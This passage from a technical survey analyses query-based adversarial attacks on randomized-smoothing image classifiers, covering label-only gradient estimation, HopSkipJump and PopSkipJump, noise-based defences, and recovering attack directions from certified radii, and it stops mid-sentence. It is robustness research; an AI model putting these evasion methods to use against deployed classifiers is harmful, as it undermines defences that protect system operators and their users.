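At x the order reverses. With β = σ = 0.25 and the mean answer subtracted, reaching C = 0.5 takes about 0.7 million majority answers but only about 0.45 million single votes. Single votes do better because the hidden noise pushes more copies across the distant boundary, which makes the rare B answers more common. This agrees with the earlier comparison of the two at x. Majority answers are informative at x only because the attacker adds noise.

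Abstentions don't protect the direction either. PREDICT abstains when a probe lands close to the boundary, where the label is least informative about the probe's direction. If the attacker counts an abstention as 0, these answers drop out of the average. For PREDICT with 100 votes and β = σ, this reduces the queries needed at the boundary from about 80,000 to about 64,000. Flipping some answers at random also gives little protection. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, flipping a share ε of the answers multiplies α by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 5% of them increases the number of queries needed by 23%.

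*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* studies a defence that adds one noise vector per query and takes no vote. It analyses attackers who see the classifier's scores, and its upper bound on the number of queries grows with the square of σ/β + 0.71. For small probes, this growth is quadratic, as in the flat case. When the defender and the attacker both used noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, one standard attack still failed on almost no images, as one would expect from a factor of about two.

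The paper also considers an attacker who repeats each query and averages the replies, but its bound on the attack's error does not fall to zero, no matter how many times each query is repeated. On a flat boundary, repetition wastes queries. With single votes and β = σ, an attack that sends each probe ten times needs four times as many queries as one that sends a different probe each time, because each new probe also tests a new direction.

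### From alignment to the length of the attack

On a flat boundary, a step in a direction with alignment C must have length R/C to reach the other side. Inserting the alignment formula gives

step length ≈ R · √(1 + (d − 1)/(qα²)).

The boundary has the same perpendicular everywhere, so the attacker can estimate the direction at any boundary point and then take the step from x. For the worked example, with R = 0.58 and reliable answers at the boundary:

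| Queries | C, d = 3,072 | Step, d = 3,072 | C, d = 150,528 | Step, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 4.1 | 0.02 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

At ImageNet size, the first hundred answers shorten the typical step from about R√d, or 225, to 28. Each further tenfold increase in queries divides the step by about √10, until it nears R and more queries barely shorten it. The step cannot be shorter than R, because C cannot exceed 1.

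The same inequality also applies to both the certificate and the leak. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reproves the smoothing theorem by bounding how fast p_A can change as x moves. The gradient of p_A has length at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density, and a half-space attains this bound. So Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and reducing it to zero takes a step of at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius R.

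By Stein's identity, the same bound limits the signal strength α. If the attacker knows the noise behind each vote at x, α is at most 2φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), which is 0.053 at p_A = 0.99. A flat boundary reaches that value, so the base classifier that makes the certificate tight also lets the attacker estimate the smoothed gradient from the fewest votes. Any other base classifier with the same p_A requires at least as many, so averaging at x takes at least 0.7 million votes at ImageNet size.

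### Estimating the gradient from the weights

An attacker with white-box access can do much better by differentiating the network. Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers this way, partly to train better ones. They replaced the hard labels with the network's probabilities, averaged the probability of the correct label over m noisy copies of x, and took the gradient of the negative logarithm of that average. They then followed this gradient using projected gradient descent, staying within an allowed distance of x.

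The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. Cohen and colleagues had suggested computing the loss on each noisy copy and then averaging the losses, but found such attacks ineffective. An attacker can raise the average loss by making the classifier badly wrong on a few copies, which takes only a few votes from the correct label. The logarithm of the average probability follows the vote much more closely.

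Salman and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier when it used only one noisy copy. It improved as m rose to 128, but not noticeably after that. The attack narrowed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so some of the apparent robustness beyond R had come from weak attacks.

They also tried a gradient-free method based on Stein's identity, which multiplies each noise vector by the network's output for that noisy copy and averages the products. In theory, this method's expected value is exactly the gradient of the smoothed probability, whereas the logarithm slightly biases the first method. It also works on hard labels. In practice the attack was quite weak, and they suspected this was because the estimate varied too much.

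The alignment formula supports them. If 99% of the votes on a CIFAR-10 image are for A, and votes are coded as 1 for A and 0 otherwise, the expected alignment from 128 noisy copies is about 0.005. A random direction typically has an alignment of magnitude 0.018, so the signal is too small to distinguish from chance. Subtracting the mean vote would raise the expected alignment to about 0.05. The network's probabilities carry somewhat more information than hard votes, but each copy still yields only one number, whereas a gradient yields d. If the network's output depended only on the distance to a flat boundary, a single gradient would point exactly in the attack direction. The attacker would then need one copy instead of the 1,600 queries it takes to reach C = 0.5 with labels.

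### Where the argument fails for curved boundaries

Stein's identity and the estimate of how much û varies around its mean hold for any boundary. But if the boundary is curved, ∇H(z) may not be perpendicular to it at z, and the answers can depend on the sideways coordinates.

Suppose the boundary curves equally in all directions, like the surface of a ball of radius ρ. A probe travels about β√d sideways, and over that distance the surface bends away from its tangent plane by about dβ²/(2ρ). To the attacker, z seems to be that far from a flat boundary. With β = 0.25 at ImageNet size, this offset stays below β only if ρ is more than about 19,000, nearly fifty times the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. In this symmetric case the average still points the right way, but α falls. The attacker can restore it by moving z until half of the answers are B. If the boundary curves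 in opposite directions, the offsets largely cancel. A lopsided boundary is worse because it tilts the average itself, which more queries can't correct.

Smaller probes reduce the tilt. *HopSkipJumpAttack* proves that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true perpendicular is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d²/(8‖∇S‖²),

where δ is the length of the probes, S is the score whose sign decides the label, and L limits how fast the gradient of S changes. To keep this bound useful, δ has to shrink like 1/d, and the attack sets it to the current distance from x divided by d. Li and colleagues' bound for their version is milder and lets δ shrink like 1/√d, which is also what the ball suggests.

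Hidden noise interferes most with small probes, so an attacker on a smoothed classifier wants β as large as the curvature allows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how large that is on networks without noise, and settled on probes about 1,700 times as long as *HopSkipJumpAttack*'s on CIFAR-10. These probes were more than half as long as the distance to the original image, yet caused no significant loss of performance. Real boundaries seem to be much flatter than the worst case in the bounds. But probes can be too large. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, raising the probe noise from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet increased the failure rates of two attacks from about 5% to 23% and 26%. Against a smoothed classifier, setting β = σ also means that the base classifier receives noise of length 137 instead of the usual 97, and a network trained for the smaller noise may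 no longer recognise the image.

The relation R/C also fails on a curved boundary, because the perpendicular at a distant point z isn't the direction of the shortest step from x, and a straight line from x along it may miss the boundary altogether. *HopSkipJumpAttack* steps along the estimated direction, returns to the boundary by binary search towards x, and estimates again. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) notes that two other attacks, GeoDA and qFool, also make a new flat approximation of the boundary in each round. *HopSkipJumpAttack* proves that, with exact gradients, the line from x to the current point would gradually become perpendicular to the boundary. This makes the point a candidate for the nearest label-changing point, but a closer one may exist elsewhere.

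For some boundary shapes, the average contains no direction. If z lies midway between two parallel boundaries, with A between them and B on both sides, a probe and its mirror image always get the same answer, so their contributions cancel. Bruna and Hsu describe the standard remedy, which is to average the d × d matrix y(uuᵀ − I) and find the dominant eigenvector of the result. The number of samples is again proportional to d, but at ImageNet size the matrix has 23 billion entries. An attacker would do better to break the symmetry by moving z closer to one of the boundaries.

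### Fewer dimensions than pixels

The number of queries needed is proportional to d only if the attack direction could point anywhere in the input space. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to affect the classifier's output in similar ways, so an attacker can draw probes from a smaller set of directions. Suppose the probes come from a k-dimensional subspace that contains a share ρ of the gradient's length. For small numbers of queries, Li and colleagues' theorem then gives an alignment of about 0.8ρ√(q/k) instead of 0.8√(q/d).

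They tried three such subspaces. The first consists of small noise images enlarged by interpolation, and the second of low-frequency patterns. The third uses the main components of gradients that the attacker computes on other networks. They report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could hold half of the gradient's length, and that this raised the alignment with 100 queries from 0.02 to around 0.06. Their formula gives about 0.04 for these values, so the gain may be closer to double than triple. Even doubling the alignment reduces the queries needed to reach a given alignment by three quarters when C is small.

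The saving shrinks as C grows, because an estimate confined to the subspace cannot have an alignment above ρ. With ρ = 0.5, reaching C = 0.1 at a flat boundary takes about 600 queries instead of 2,400, but C = 0.4 takes 26,000 instead of 45,000, and C = 0.6 cannot be reached. With this ρ, the attacker's step is at least 2R unless they later search outside the subspace.

A random subspace neither helps nor hurts at first, because it contains only about √(k/d) of the gradient's length and k cancels out of the formula. *Subspace Attack* (2019) found something similar in practice. Its attack used the classifier's scores and worked in random subspaces, and its failure rate and query counts were nearly the same for all subspaces of more than about 500 dimensions.

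Plan and colleagues use the direction's structure after the queries instead of before. The probes cover all d dimensions, and the statistician then replaces û with the nearest vector that has the assumed structure. If the true direction has only s non-zero coordinates, the number of answers needed is on the order of s·log(2d/s). With s = 1,000 at ImageNet size, that is about 6,000 times an unspecified constant, and the attacker keeps the 1,000 largest entries of û. The same reasoning covers directions that are sparse after a change of basis. Photographs are roughly sparse in a wavelet basis, but the attacker needs this to be true of the network's gradient.

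*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies the ±1 average in the latent space of a generative model, the shorter list of numbers from which the model builds an image. The attacker adds noise to those numbers, queries the resulting image and averages as before. This gives a direction perpendicular to the boundary in latent space. The generator can stretch some directions more than others, so the shortest step to the boundary in latent space may not produce the smallest change in the pixels, and R measures distance in pixels.

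## Attacks that see only labels

The averaging estimate gives an attacker the direction at one point on the boundary. A complete label-only attack also has to find that point, use the direction to get closer to the original image x, and divide a limited number of queries between those two tasks. *HopSkipJumpAttack* introduced HopSkipJump, an attack that does this in a loop.

### The HopSkipJump loop

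The attacker starts from any image that the system labels differently from x. One way to get such an image is to mix more and more random noise into x until the label changes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label starts from a photograph that already has it. Each round then has three steps:

1. **Binary search.** The attacker queries the midpoint of the line between the current image and x, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. At ImageNet size, about 26 queries locate the boundary to the precision that the attack requires.
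2. **Direction estimate.** The attacker averages ±1 answers around the boundary point, with 100√t probes in round t.
3. **Step.** The attacker moves from the boundary point along the estimated direction, deeper into the region with the wrong label. The step starts at the distance to x divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the new image has the wrong label.

The next search runs from the new image back towards x and meets the boundary at a point closer to x. Suppose the boundary is flat, its nearest point is 0.58 from x, and the current point lies on the boundary 10 away from that nearest point. With a perfect direction estimate, a step of 10 followed by a search crosses the boundary only 0.55 from the nearest point, which is 0.80 from x. If the estimate is poor, most of the step runs parallel to the boundary and the new crossing point is little closer to x than the current one.

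On 100 ImageNet photographs and an undefended network, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 9.75 long after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Boundary Attack is an older method that tries random steps towards x and keeps those that preserve the wrong label. Its medians after the same numbers of queries were 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71. HopSkipJump's perturbations were still shrinking when the experiment stopped at 25,000 queries. Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder, and HopSkipJump's median was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes.

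### Why random answers break the loop

The binary search relies on every answer being correct. If 5% of answers are wrong, a search of 26 queries contains at least one wrong answer about three times in four. A wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and no later query can recover it. Halving the step has the same weakness, because it stops at the first answer that shows a changed label.

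A smoothed classifier's majority label is reliable far from the decision boundary but close to random on it. When an attacker searches for the boundary, the early queries therefore return reliable labels, but later queries, which fall closer to the boundary, may return wrong ones. With σ = 0.25 and 100 votes per answer, the search can easily stop 0.03 from the boundary.

That would be harmless with large probes, but HopSkipJump's are tiny. At a distance of 10 from an ImageNet-sized image, the probe noise is about 0.00000017 per coordinate, so an error of 0.03 is about 180,000 times as large. The probes then either all get the same answer or get random answers almost unrelated to their directions. The flat-boundary formula for hidden noise implies that even an attacker exactly on the boundary would need about 30 billion times as many queries as without smoothing.

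### PopSkipJump

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues redesigned the loop for systems that give random answers. PopSkipJump replaces the binary search with one that fits a curve. Let t be the position on the line, from 0 at the current image to 1 at x. The attack assumes that the system returns the original label with probability

p(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + e^(−4a(t − c))).

Here c is the point where the original label and a changed one are equally likely, a is the steepness of the transition, and ε is the share of answers that are wrong even far from the boundary. With ε = 0 and an infinite a, the curve becomes an ordinary sharp boundary. Smoothing produces a curve of nearly this shape, because the probability that a single vote near a flat boundary returns a given label follows the normal distribution function Φ. Taking the majority of 100 votes makes the transition about eight times as steep.

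The attacker begins with a grid of possible values for c, a and ε and treats them all as equally likely. At each step, they calculate which position on the line would give the most information about the three values, query it, and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule. A wrong answer now only shifts the probabilities, and later answers can reverse the shift.

The fitted curve also determines how many probes the direction estimate needs. PopSkipJump calculates the alignment that HopSkipJump would reach in the same round with reliable answers, then uses the alignment formula to find how many noisy answers give the same alignment. It repeats this calculation after every ten search queries. The search ends when the required number of probes changes by no more than ten, because further searching would use more queries than it saves.

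PopSkipJump makes three smaller changes. It doesn't test whether each step has succeeded, because a reliable test would take many queries. It extends the search line by half its length beyond the new image, so the line is more likely to cover both sides of the boundary. It also uses the much larger probes described earlier.

The larger probes seem to account for much of the improvement. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared PopSkipJump with a version of HopSkipJump that repeats every query and takes the majority answer. Even with little noise, that version needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match PopSkipJump. Giving it PopSkipJump's probe size improved it dramatically, although PopSkipJump remained more efficient. Choosing the sample size carefully appears to matter less. When answers were reliable, using up to five times as many probes per round barely changed the distance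 reached for a given total number of queries, and the researchers concede that their formulas are not essential to the attack's success.

### Flipped labels on MNIST

Their simplest test used 500 MNIST digits and a network whose answers they randomly replaced with another label in 0%, 5% or 10% of queries. The table gives the median distance each attack reached, with the median number of queries in brackets.

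| Answers replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 (14,270) | 0.61 (12,844) | 0.59 (38,532) |
| 5% | 0.63 (17,856) | 2.16 (13,333) | 0.75 (42,009) |
| 10% | 0.65 (17,931) | 3.67 (13,108) | 1.32 (40,813) |

These distances come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives them as a hundred times smaller (0.006, 0.022 and 0.036 for HopSkipJump), but the ratios are nearly the same. Replacing 5% of answers made HopSkipJump's perturbations about 3.5 times as long, while PopSkipJump's stayed almost the same length with only a quarter more queries. Boundary Attack did worst, with its distance rising from 0.46 to 15.58 at the same noise level.

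The distances measure how good the attack's direction was. For the evaluation, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used their own access to the network to find exactly where the line from x through the attack's final image crossed the boundary. A real attacker would need more queries to find that crossing and confirm that the label had changed.

### PopSkipJump against randomized defences

They also tested four ways of making a classifier random on MNIST and CIFAR-10:

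- drawing the label at random according to the network's output probabilities;
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network;
- random cropping and resizing of the image;
- Gaussian noise on the input, as in smoothing.

In each case, including the smoothing test, the attacker received the label from a single random draw, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues mention that Cohen and colleagues had proposed majority votes for smoothing.

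After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distance was about the same for every defence and noise level, and matched HopSkipJump's on the network without randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that these defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. PopSkipJump also did about as well as white-box attacks on 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images with randomly drawn labels.

Matching HopSkipJump could take far more queries, and some attacks needed around a million at the highest noise levels. Smoothing took the fewest queries to attack of the four defences, in the tens of thousands, while the others took hundreds of thousands or more.

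But the smoothing noise in these tests was very small, at most σ = 0.01 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value is a fiftieth of the 0.25 in the worked example. At a distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump's probe noise is also 0.005, so on a flat boundary the smoothing noise only doubles the number of queries. Against σ = 0.25, the same probes would need about 2,500 times as many single votes as without smoothing, or 40 times as many majority answers from 100 votes each. The attacker could reduce these numbers with larger probes if the smoothed boundary were flat enough. The experiments show that PopSkipJump works with random answers, but they didn't measure how many queries it needs at the noise levels that give useful certificates.

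### Three attacks on a smoothed ImageNet classifier

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, used larger noise and answered each query with the majority of several votes. They attacked 200 random ImageNet photographs with up to 2,000 queries each. Besides HopSkipJump, they used SurFree, which approximates the boundary geometrically and doesn't estimate a direction, and RayS, which tries many directions and keeps the one in which the boundary is nearest.

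Smoothing a standard ResNet-50 network with σ = 0.05 reduced its accuracy by 3%, and σ = 0.15 reduced it by 12%. After retraining on noisy photographs, the network again lost about 12% with σ = 0.25.

The attacks produced perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii. Fewer votes per prediction gave better protection against all three attacks. More noise did not help much. The retrained network with σ = 0.25 was no more robust than the original with σ = 0.15, and against RayS it was less robust than the unsmoothed original. Certifying a large radius requires many votes and a large σ, so Maho and colleagues conclude that the settings recommended for certification often conflict with those that protect an accurate classifier in practice.

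They attribute the effect of the votes mainly to the binary search. With few votes, the search ends at widely scattered points, and HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because every probe around such a point got the same answer. RayS was affected least, since it can make progress without an exact search. The direction estimate degraded less than the search did. When the probe noise was larger than σ, estimates made with and without smoothing agreed closely, as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

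Random answers also make a successful attack harder to define. A point exactly on the smoothed boundary gets the wrong label only half of the time. Maho and colleagues therefore define success by the probability of a wrong answer, and derive how far past the boundary the attacker must go to reach a given probability. With 100 votes and σ = 0.25, their formula gives a distance of only about 0.026 for an 80% chance of a wrong answer. In their experiments, requiring a higher probability also lengthened the perturbations only slightly.

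The factor of 30 is limited evidence that smoothing hinders attacks, because attacks with so few queries would miss the certified radius by a wide margin even if smoothing did not hinder them. At σ = 0.05, even 100,000 unanimous votes cannot certify a radius above about 0.19. HopSkipJump's median perturbation on an undefended ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries was 9.75, about 50 times that radius.

### How curvature moves the smoothed boundary

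Some of the gap may still be real, because smoothing can move the boundary away from x. Maho and colleagues explain this with an approximation from reliability engineering. If a point with label A lies at a distance of bσ from the base classifier's boundary, the share of votes for B is roughly

Φ(−b) · ∏ 1/√(1 + bκᵢ),

where the product runs over the d − 1 sideways directions and κᵢ is the boundary's curvature in each of them, multiplied by σ. For a flat boundary every κᵢ is zero, and smoothing leaves the boundary where it is.

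If the boundary curves around x like the inside of a bowl, the κᵢ are negative and the product is greater than one. B can then get half of the votes at a point that the base classifier still labels A, so the smoothed boundary is closer to x than the base boundary is. If the B region instead bulges towards x, the smoothed boundary is further away by the same argument.

Smoothing shrinks a bulge because most noisy copies of a point on its surface land outside it. This effect can be very large in high dimensions. At σ = 0.05, the noise on an ImageNet-sized image has a length of about 19.4. A ball-shaped B region with a radius of 19 would disappear from the smoothed classifier, because nearly all noisy copies of even its centre would land outside it.

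Maho and colleagues illustrate the shift with one photograph. They used a white-box attack to find a nearby point on the base classifier's boundary, then continued in the same direction until the smoothed classifier's answer changed, about 4.0 further on. This supports their explanation, but the attack chose that direction for the base classifier. The smoothed boundary may be closer in another direction, so smoothing may have increased the shortest distance to the boundary by less than 4.0. Their explanation also requires most photographs to face bulges of this kind, which one example cannot establish.

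### Query budgets and adaptation

The two groups seem to disagree about whether randomness protects a classifier. Much of the disagreement comes from the attacks they used. Maho and colleagues used three attacks that assume reliable answers. None fits a curve to noisy answers or adjusts its probes to σ.

The budgets also differed greatly relative to the input dimension. HopSkipJump's 12,844 queries on MNIST are about 16 for each of the 784 pixels, while 2,000 queries on ImageNet are one for every 75 input values. If an attacker used all 2,000 for a single direction estimate at a flat boundary, with every answer reliable, the alignment would be only about 0.09. A step in that direction would have to be about 11 times the true distance to reach the boundary. HopSkipJump also has to divide its 2,000 queries among about eight rounds. With probe noise equal to σ and 100 votes per answer, an alignment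 of 0.5 takes about 80,000 queries, forty times the budget.

The results are therefore compatible. Randomness can stop an attack that is not designed for it, especially one with few queries, but an adapted attacker can get past it by using more queries. Neither group tested an adapted attack at the noise levels that certificates normally use, so the number of queries needed against a smoothed ImageNet classifier has been calculated but not measured.

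Maho and colleagues' finding about votes also fits the flat-boundary formula. With probe noise of σ/10, an attacker needs about 40 times as many queries when each answer is a single vote as when it is a majority of 100. Using fewer votes also makes answers less reliable for ordinary users. At a point where A has 60% of the votes, a majority of 9 is wrong about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for a majority of 101.

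This protection works only if the attacker has to learn from the system's answers. Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied white-box attackers, who can draw as many random samples as they like. Drawing more samples made the attack stronger, but the number of samples the defender used per prediction did not affect robustness. When the defender uses more samples, the gradient at prediction time points closer to the attacker's estimate but also becomes shorter, and on average the two effects cancel. Their analysis covers networks that average their outputs. They note that it doesn't apply directly to the voting that Cohen and colleagues use, though they expect it could be extended.

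### Noise without a certificate

If a few noisy answers are enough to confuse an attacker, a defender might add noise without using votes or certificates. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed this defence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* and tested it against eight attacks. They reported that even small noise can neutralize most query-based attacks with little loss of accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* studies the same defence and argues that such results overestimate the protection small noise gives, because an attacker can respond with larger probes.

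The paper's main experiments give the attacker the classifier's scores and up to 10,000 queries, and let it change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment set the defender's noise to 0.02 and let the attacker repeat each query and average the scores. This hardly helped NES, an attack that estimates gradients from noisy copies much as the ±1 average does. With ten repetitions of each query within the same 10,000-query limit, its failure rate fell from 48% to 44% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 76% to 78% on ImageNet. NES used probe noise of 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's.

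Choosing a better probe size helps much more. In a later comparison, the researchers tuned both the probe size and the number of repetitions for each attack. With the same defensive noise of 0.02, NES failed on only 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 25% of ImageNet images. The two experiments may have used different networks, but the difference is in the direction the hidden-noise formula predicts. The defence reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

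A network fine-tuned on noisy images can tolerate more noise. With noise of 0.05 at prediction time, NES's failure rate rose to 52% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the fine-tuning, which caused 41% of attacks to fail even without that noise. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone stopped only 3% of attacks, so the improvement came mainly from the noise.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024) add the noise inside the network, near its last layer. To make progress, the attacker needs to see how small changes to the input affect the output. Noise can hide this effect when it is added to a layer to which the output is very sensitive. The researchers found that, for the same loss of accuracy, noise in deeper layers usually hid the effect better. They tested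 the defence on ImageNet against the Square attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the correct label's score. With a defence that reduced accuracy by about 2%, a VGG19 network still classified 22.2% of images correctly after 10,000 queries, compared with 17.8% with noise on the input and 0% with no defence.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested two label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. SignFlip, which repeatedly shrinks the perturbation and reverses random parts of it, left the undefended VGG19 correct on 6.4% of images. Noise on the input raised this to 86.0%, and noise on the features raised it to 76.5%. Against RayS, the model was correct on only 8.1% of images with input noise and 15.4% with feature noise, even though nobody had adapted the attack to the noise. As in Maho and colleagues' experiment, RayS probably did well because it depends less on locating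 the boundary exactly. A defence that stops one unadapted attack may therefore do little against another.

They tested adaptation by averaging for score-based attacks, but did not run adapted versions of the label-only attacks. When the score-based Square attack repeated each query ten times and had ten times the budget, the share of CIFAR-10 images that VGG19 still labelled correctly fell from 61.0% to 23.1% with noise on the features, and from 30.6% to 3.2% with noise on the input.

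*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that avoids randomness, because an attacker can average randomness away. The defence changes the probabilities that the system returns, always in the same way for the same input, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy does not drop.

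They tested it on 1,000 images per dataset with up to 1,000 queries each. On CIFAR-10, it cut the Square attack's success rate from 88% to 4% under a limit on straight-line distance, and from 99% to 31% under a limit on the change to each pixel value. For comparison, input noise of 0.01 left the per-pixel rate at 81%. Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the misleading direction, but on CIFAR-10 its average angle from the undefended direction was only about 25° to 28°. A direction 27° off still has an alignment of 0.89, so the angle alone doesn't explain why so many attacks failed.

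The table gives the share of images that withstood the Square attack under each of the three kinds of defence, before and after adaptation.

| Defence | Test | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | 30% | 12% |
| Input noise, σ = 0.02 | ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 35% | 17% |
| Feature noise | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries (10,000 when adapted) | 61% | 23% |
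| Gradient confusion | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 66% | 70% |

The adapted attack in the first three rows repeats each query ten times and averages the answers. Averaging only wastes queries against gradient confusion, because every repetition returns the same probabilities. The last row therefore shows the better of two adaptations, the one that reverses direction when progress stalls. This adaptation did worse than the ordinary attack, so it was a weak test of the defence.

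A simpler adaptation is to ignore the probabilities and use a label-only attack. Gradient confusion never changes the label, so HopSkipJump and RayS would get the same answers as from the undefended network. Javeri and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that use scores and did not test label-only attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested them against an earlier defence that also alters the scores and tries to preserve the label. A ResNet-50 with that defence stayed correct on 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images under RayS and 20.4% under SignFlip, compared with 0.1% and 20.5% without any defence.

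## Attacks that use certificates

A certified radius R shows at least how far a point is from the decision boundary, as well as which side the point is on, which is all a label shows. An attacker can compare the radii at several nearby points to work out which way the boundary lies.

### Recovering the direction from radii

If the boundary is flat, R is the exact distance to it. A small step by the attacker reduces R by the step's component in the attack direction w, so moving perpendicular to w doesn't change R.

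Suppose an input has just two values and the system returns a radius of 0.58 at x. Adding 0.1 to the first value lowers the radius to 0.52, and adding 0.1 to the second value instead lowers it to 0.50. The attacker divides these drops, 0.06 and 0.08, by 0.1 to get the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). A step of just over 0.58 in that direction, which adds about 0.35 to the first value and 0.46 to the second, changes the label.

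The method works in any number of dimensions. One exact reading at x and one for each of the d input values give every component of w, so d + 1 readings recover the attack direction. For an ImageNet-size image, that is 150,529 readings.

An attacker with fewer queries can measure k random perpendicular directions. The projection of w onto these directions has about k/d of w's squared length, so the alignment C is about √(k/d). The table compares this alignment with that of the ±1 average of labels at a flat boundary, for d = 150,528.

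| Alignment | Exact radii needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 38,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.9 | 122,000 | 1.0 million |
| 1 | 150,529 | no finite number |

For a rough estimate of w, an exact radius is only about as useful as 1.6 labels, even though it contains far more information than one label. This is because each reading tests only one direction, and almost all of w lies in directions the attacker hasn't tried yet. The extra precision matters only when the attacker wants an alignment close to 1.

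With radii, the attacker can also work at x itself, without first finding an image with a different label and searching for the boundary. The attacker can then test any guess at the direction with one extra query, because on a flat boundary the fall in R divided by the step length equals the guess's alignment with the true direction.

Whatever the shape of the boundary, R cannot change by more than the distance moved. This follows from Salman and colleagues' bound on Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the worked example, every point 0.1 from x must therefore have an exact radius between 0.48 and 0.68. If a step lowers R by the length of the step, the attacker knows that no other direction could have lowered it faster.

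### How sampling error limits the leak

Real systems estimate the radius R from votes. When A gets 99% of 100,000 votes, random sampling error changes the estimate by about 0.003. CERTIFY's confidence bound also makes every estimate slightly too low, but by almost the same amount at neighbouring points, so most of this error cancels when the attacker subtracts one estimate from another.

An error of 0.003 is large compared with the changes in R that the attacker wants to measure. Adding 0.1 to one value of an ImageNet-size image typically changes R by 0.1/√d, or 0.00026.

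Longer steps help, because they change R by more while the error stays the same. Suppose the attacker takes steps of length h in d perpendicular directions and each reading has an error of about e. They can repeat the reading at x until its own error is negligible. Each component of the estimated direction is then off by about e/h, and all d errors together have a length of e√d/h. Since w has length 1,

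C ≈ 1/√(1 + d·e²/h²).

The table gives the resulting alignment for the worked example at ImageNet size, using all 150,529 readings.

| Step length h | C with 100,000 votes per radius | C with 1,000 votes per radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

A single colour value can't change by more than 1, so a step of 10 has to change many values. The attacker could raise half of them by 0.026, or about 7 grey levels, and lower the other half by the same amount, using a different pattern for each step. This works only if the boundary stays nearly flat over a distance 17 times as long as the distance from x to the boundary.

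Computation is a more serious obstacle. At the 2019 speed of 110 seconds per certificate, computing 150,529 radii would take about 190 days on one graphics card. Radii also require far more votes than averaging single votes at x. To reach C = 0.5 from x, the attacker needs about 38,000 radii, for which the defender computes 3.8 billion votes, while averaging takes about 0.45 million. An attacker who pays per query would still prefer radii because fewer queries are needed.

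Some radii reveal no direction. If x is far from the boundary, all 100,000 votes agree and CERTIFY returns its maximum, 0.95 in this example, at x and at every nearby point.

### When falling radii lead nowhere

When the boundary is curved, comparing radii gives the direction in which R falls fastest at x, which is not necessarily the direction of the nearest label change. With two labels, p_A also falls fastest in this direction, so the attacker is estimating the same vector as with the ±1 average.

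Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier never changes its label. The base classifier labels a narrow strip B and everything on either side of it A. With σ = 0.25 and a strip 0.26 wide, A gets 60% of the votes even at the centre of the strip, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere. Yet the certified radius at the centre is only 0.063. An attacker who kept moving towards smaller radii would stop there, because no direction reduces the radius further, and the label would still be A.

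The example also shows that R can be far smaller than the true distance. For real networks, the only way to find out how much smaller is to attack them. In an early test, Cohen and colleagues' gradient attack on ImageNet succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% of the time within 2R.

### Certified balls as a guide to step size

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, used certificates much more fully by computing a new one at every step of the attack. They write that the 2019 paper gave no quantitative results for its attack, although that paper reported the two success rates above.

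Their attacker knows σ and can compute gradients. A hard vote has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. The attack then has two stages:

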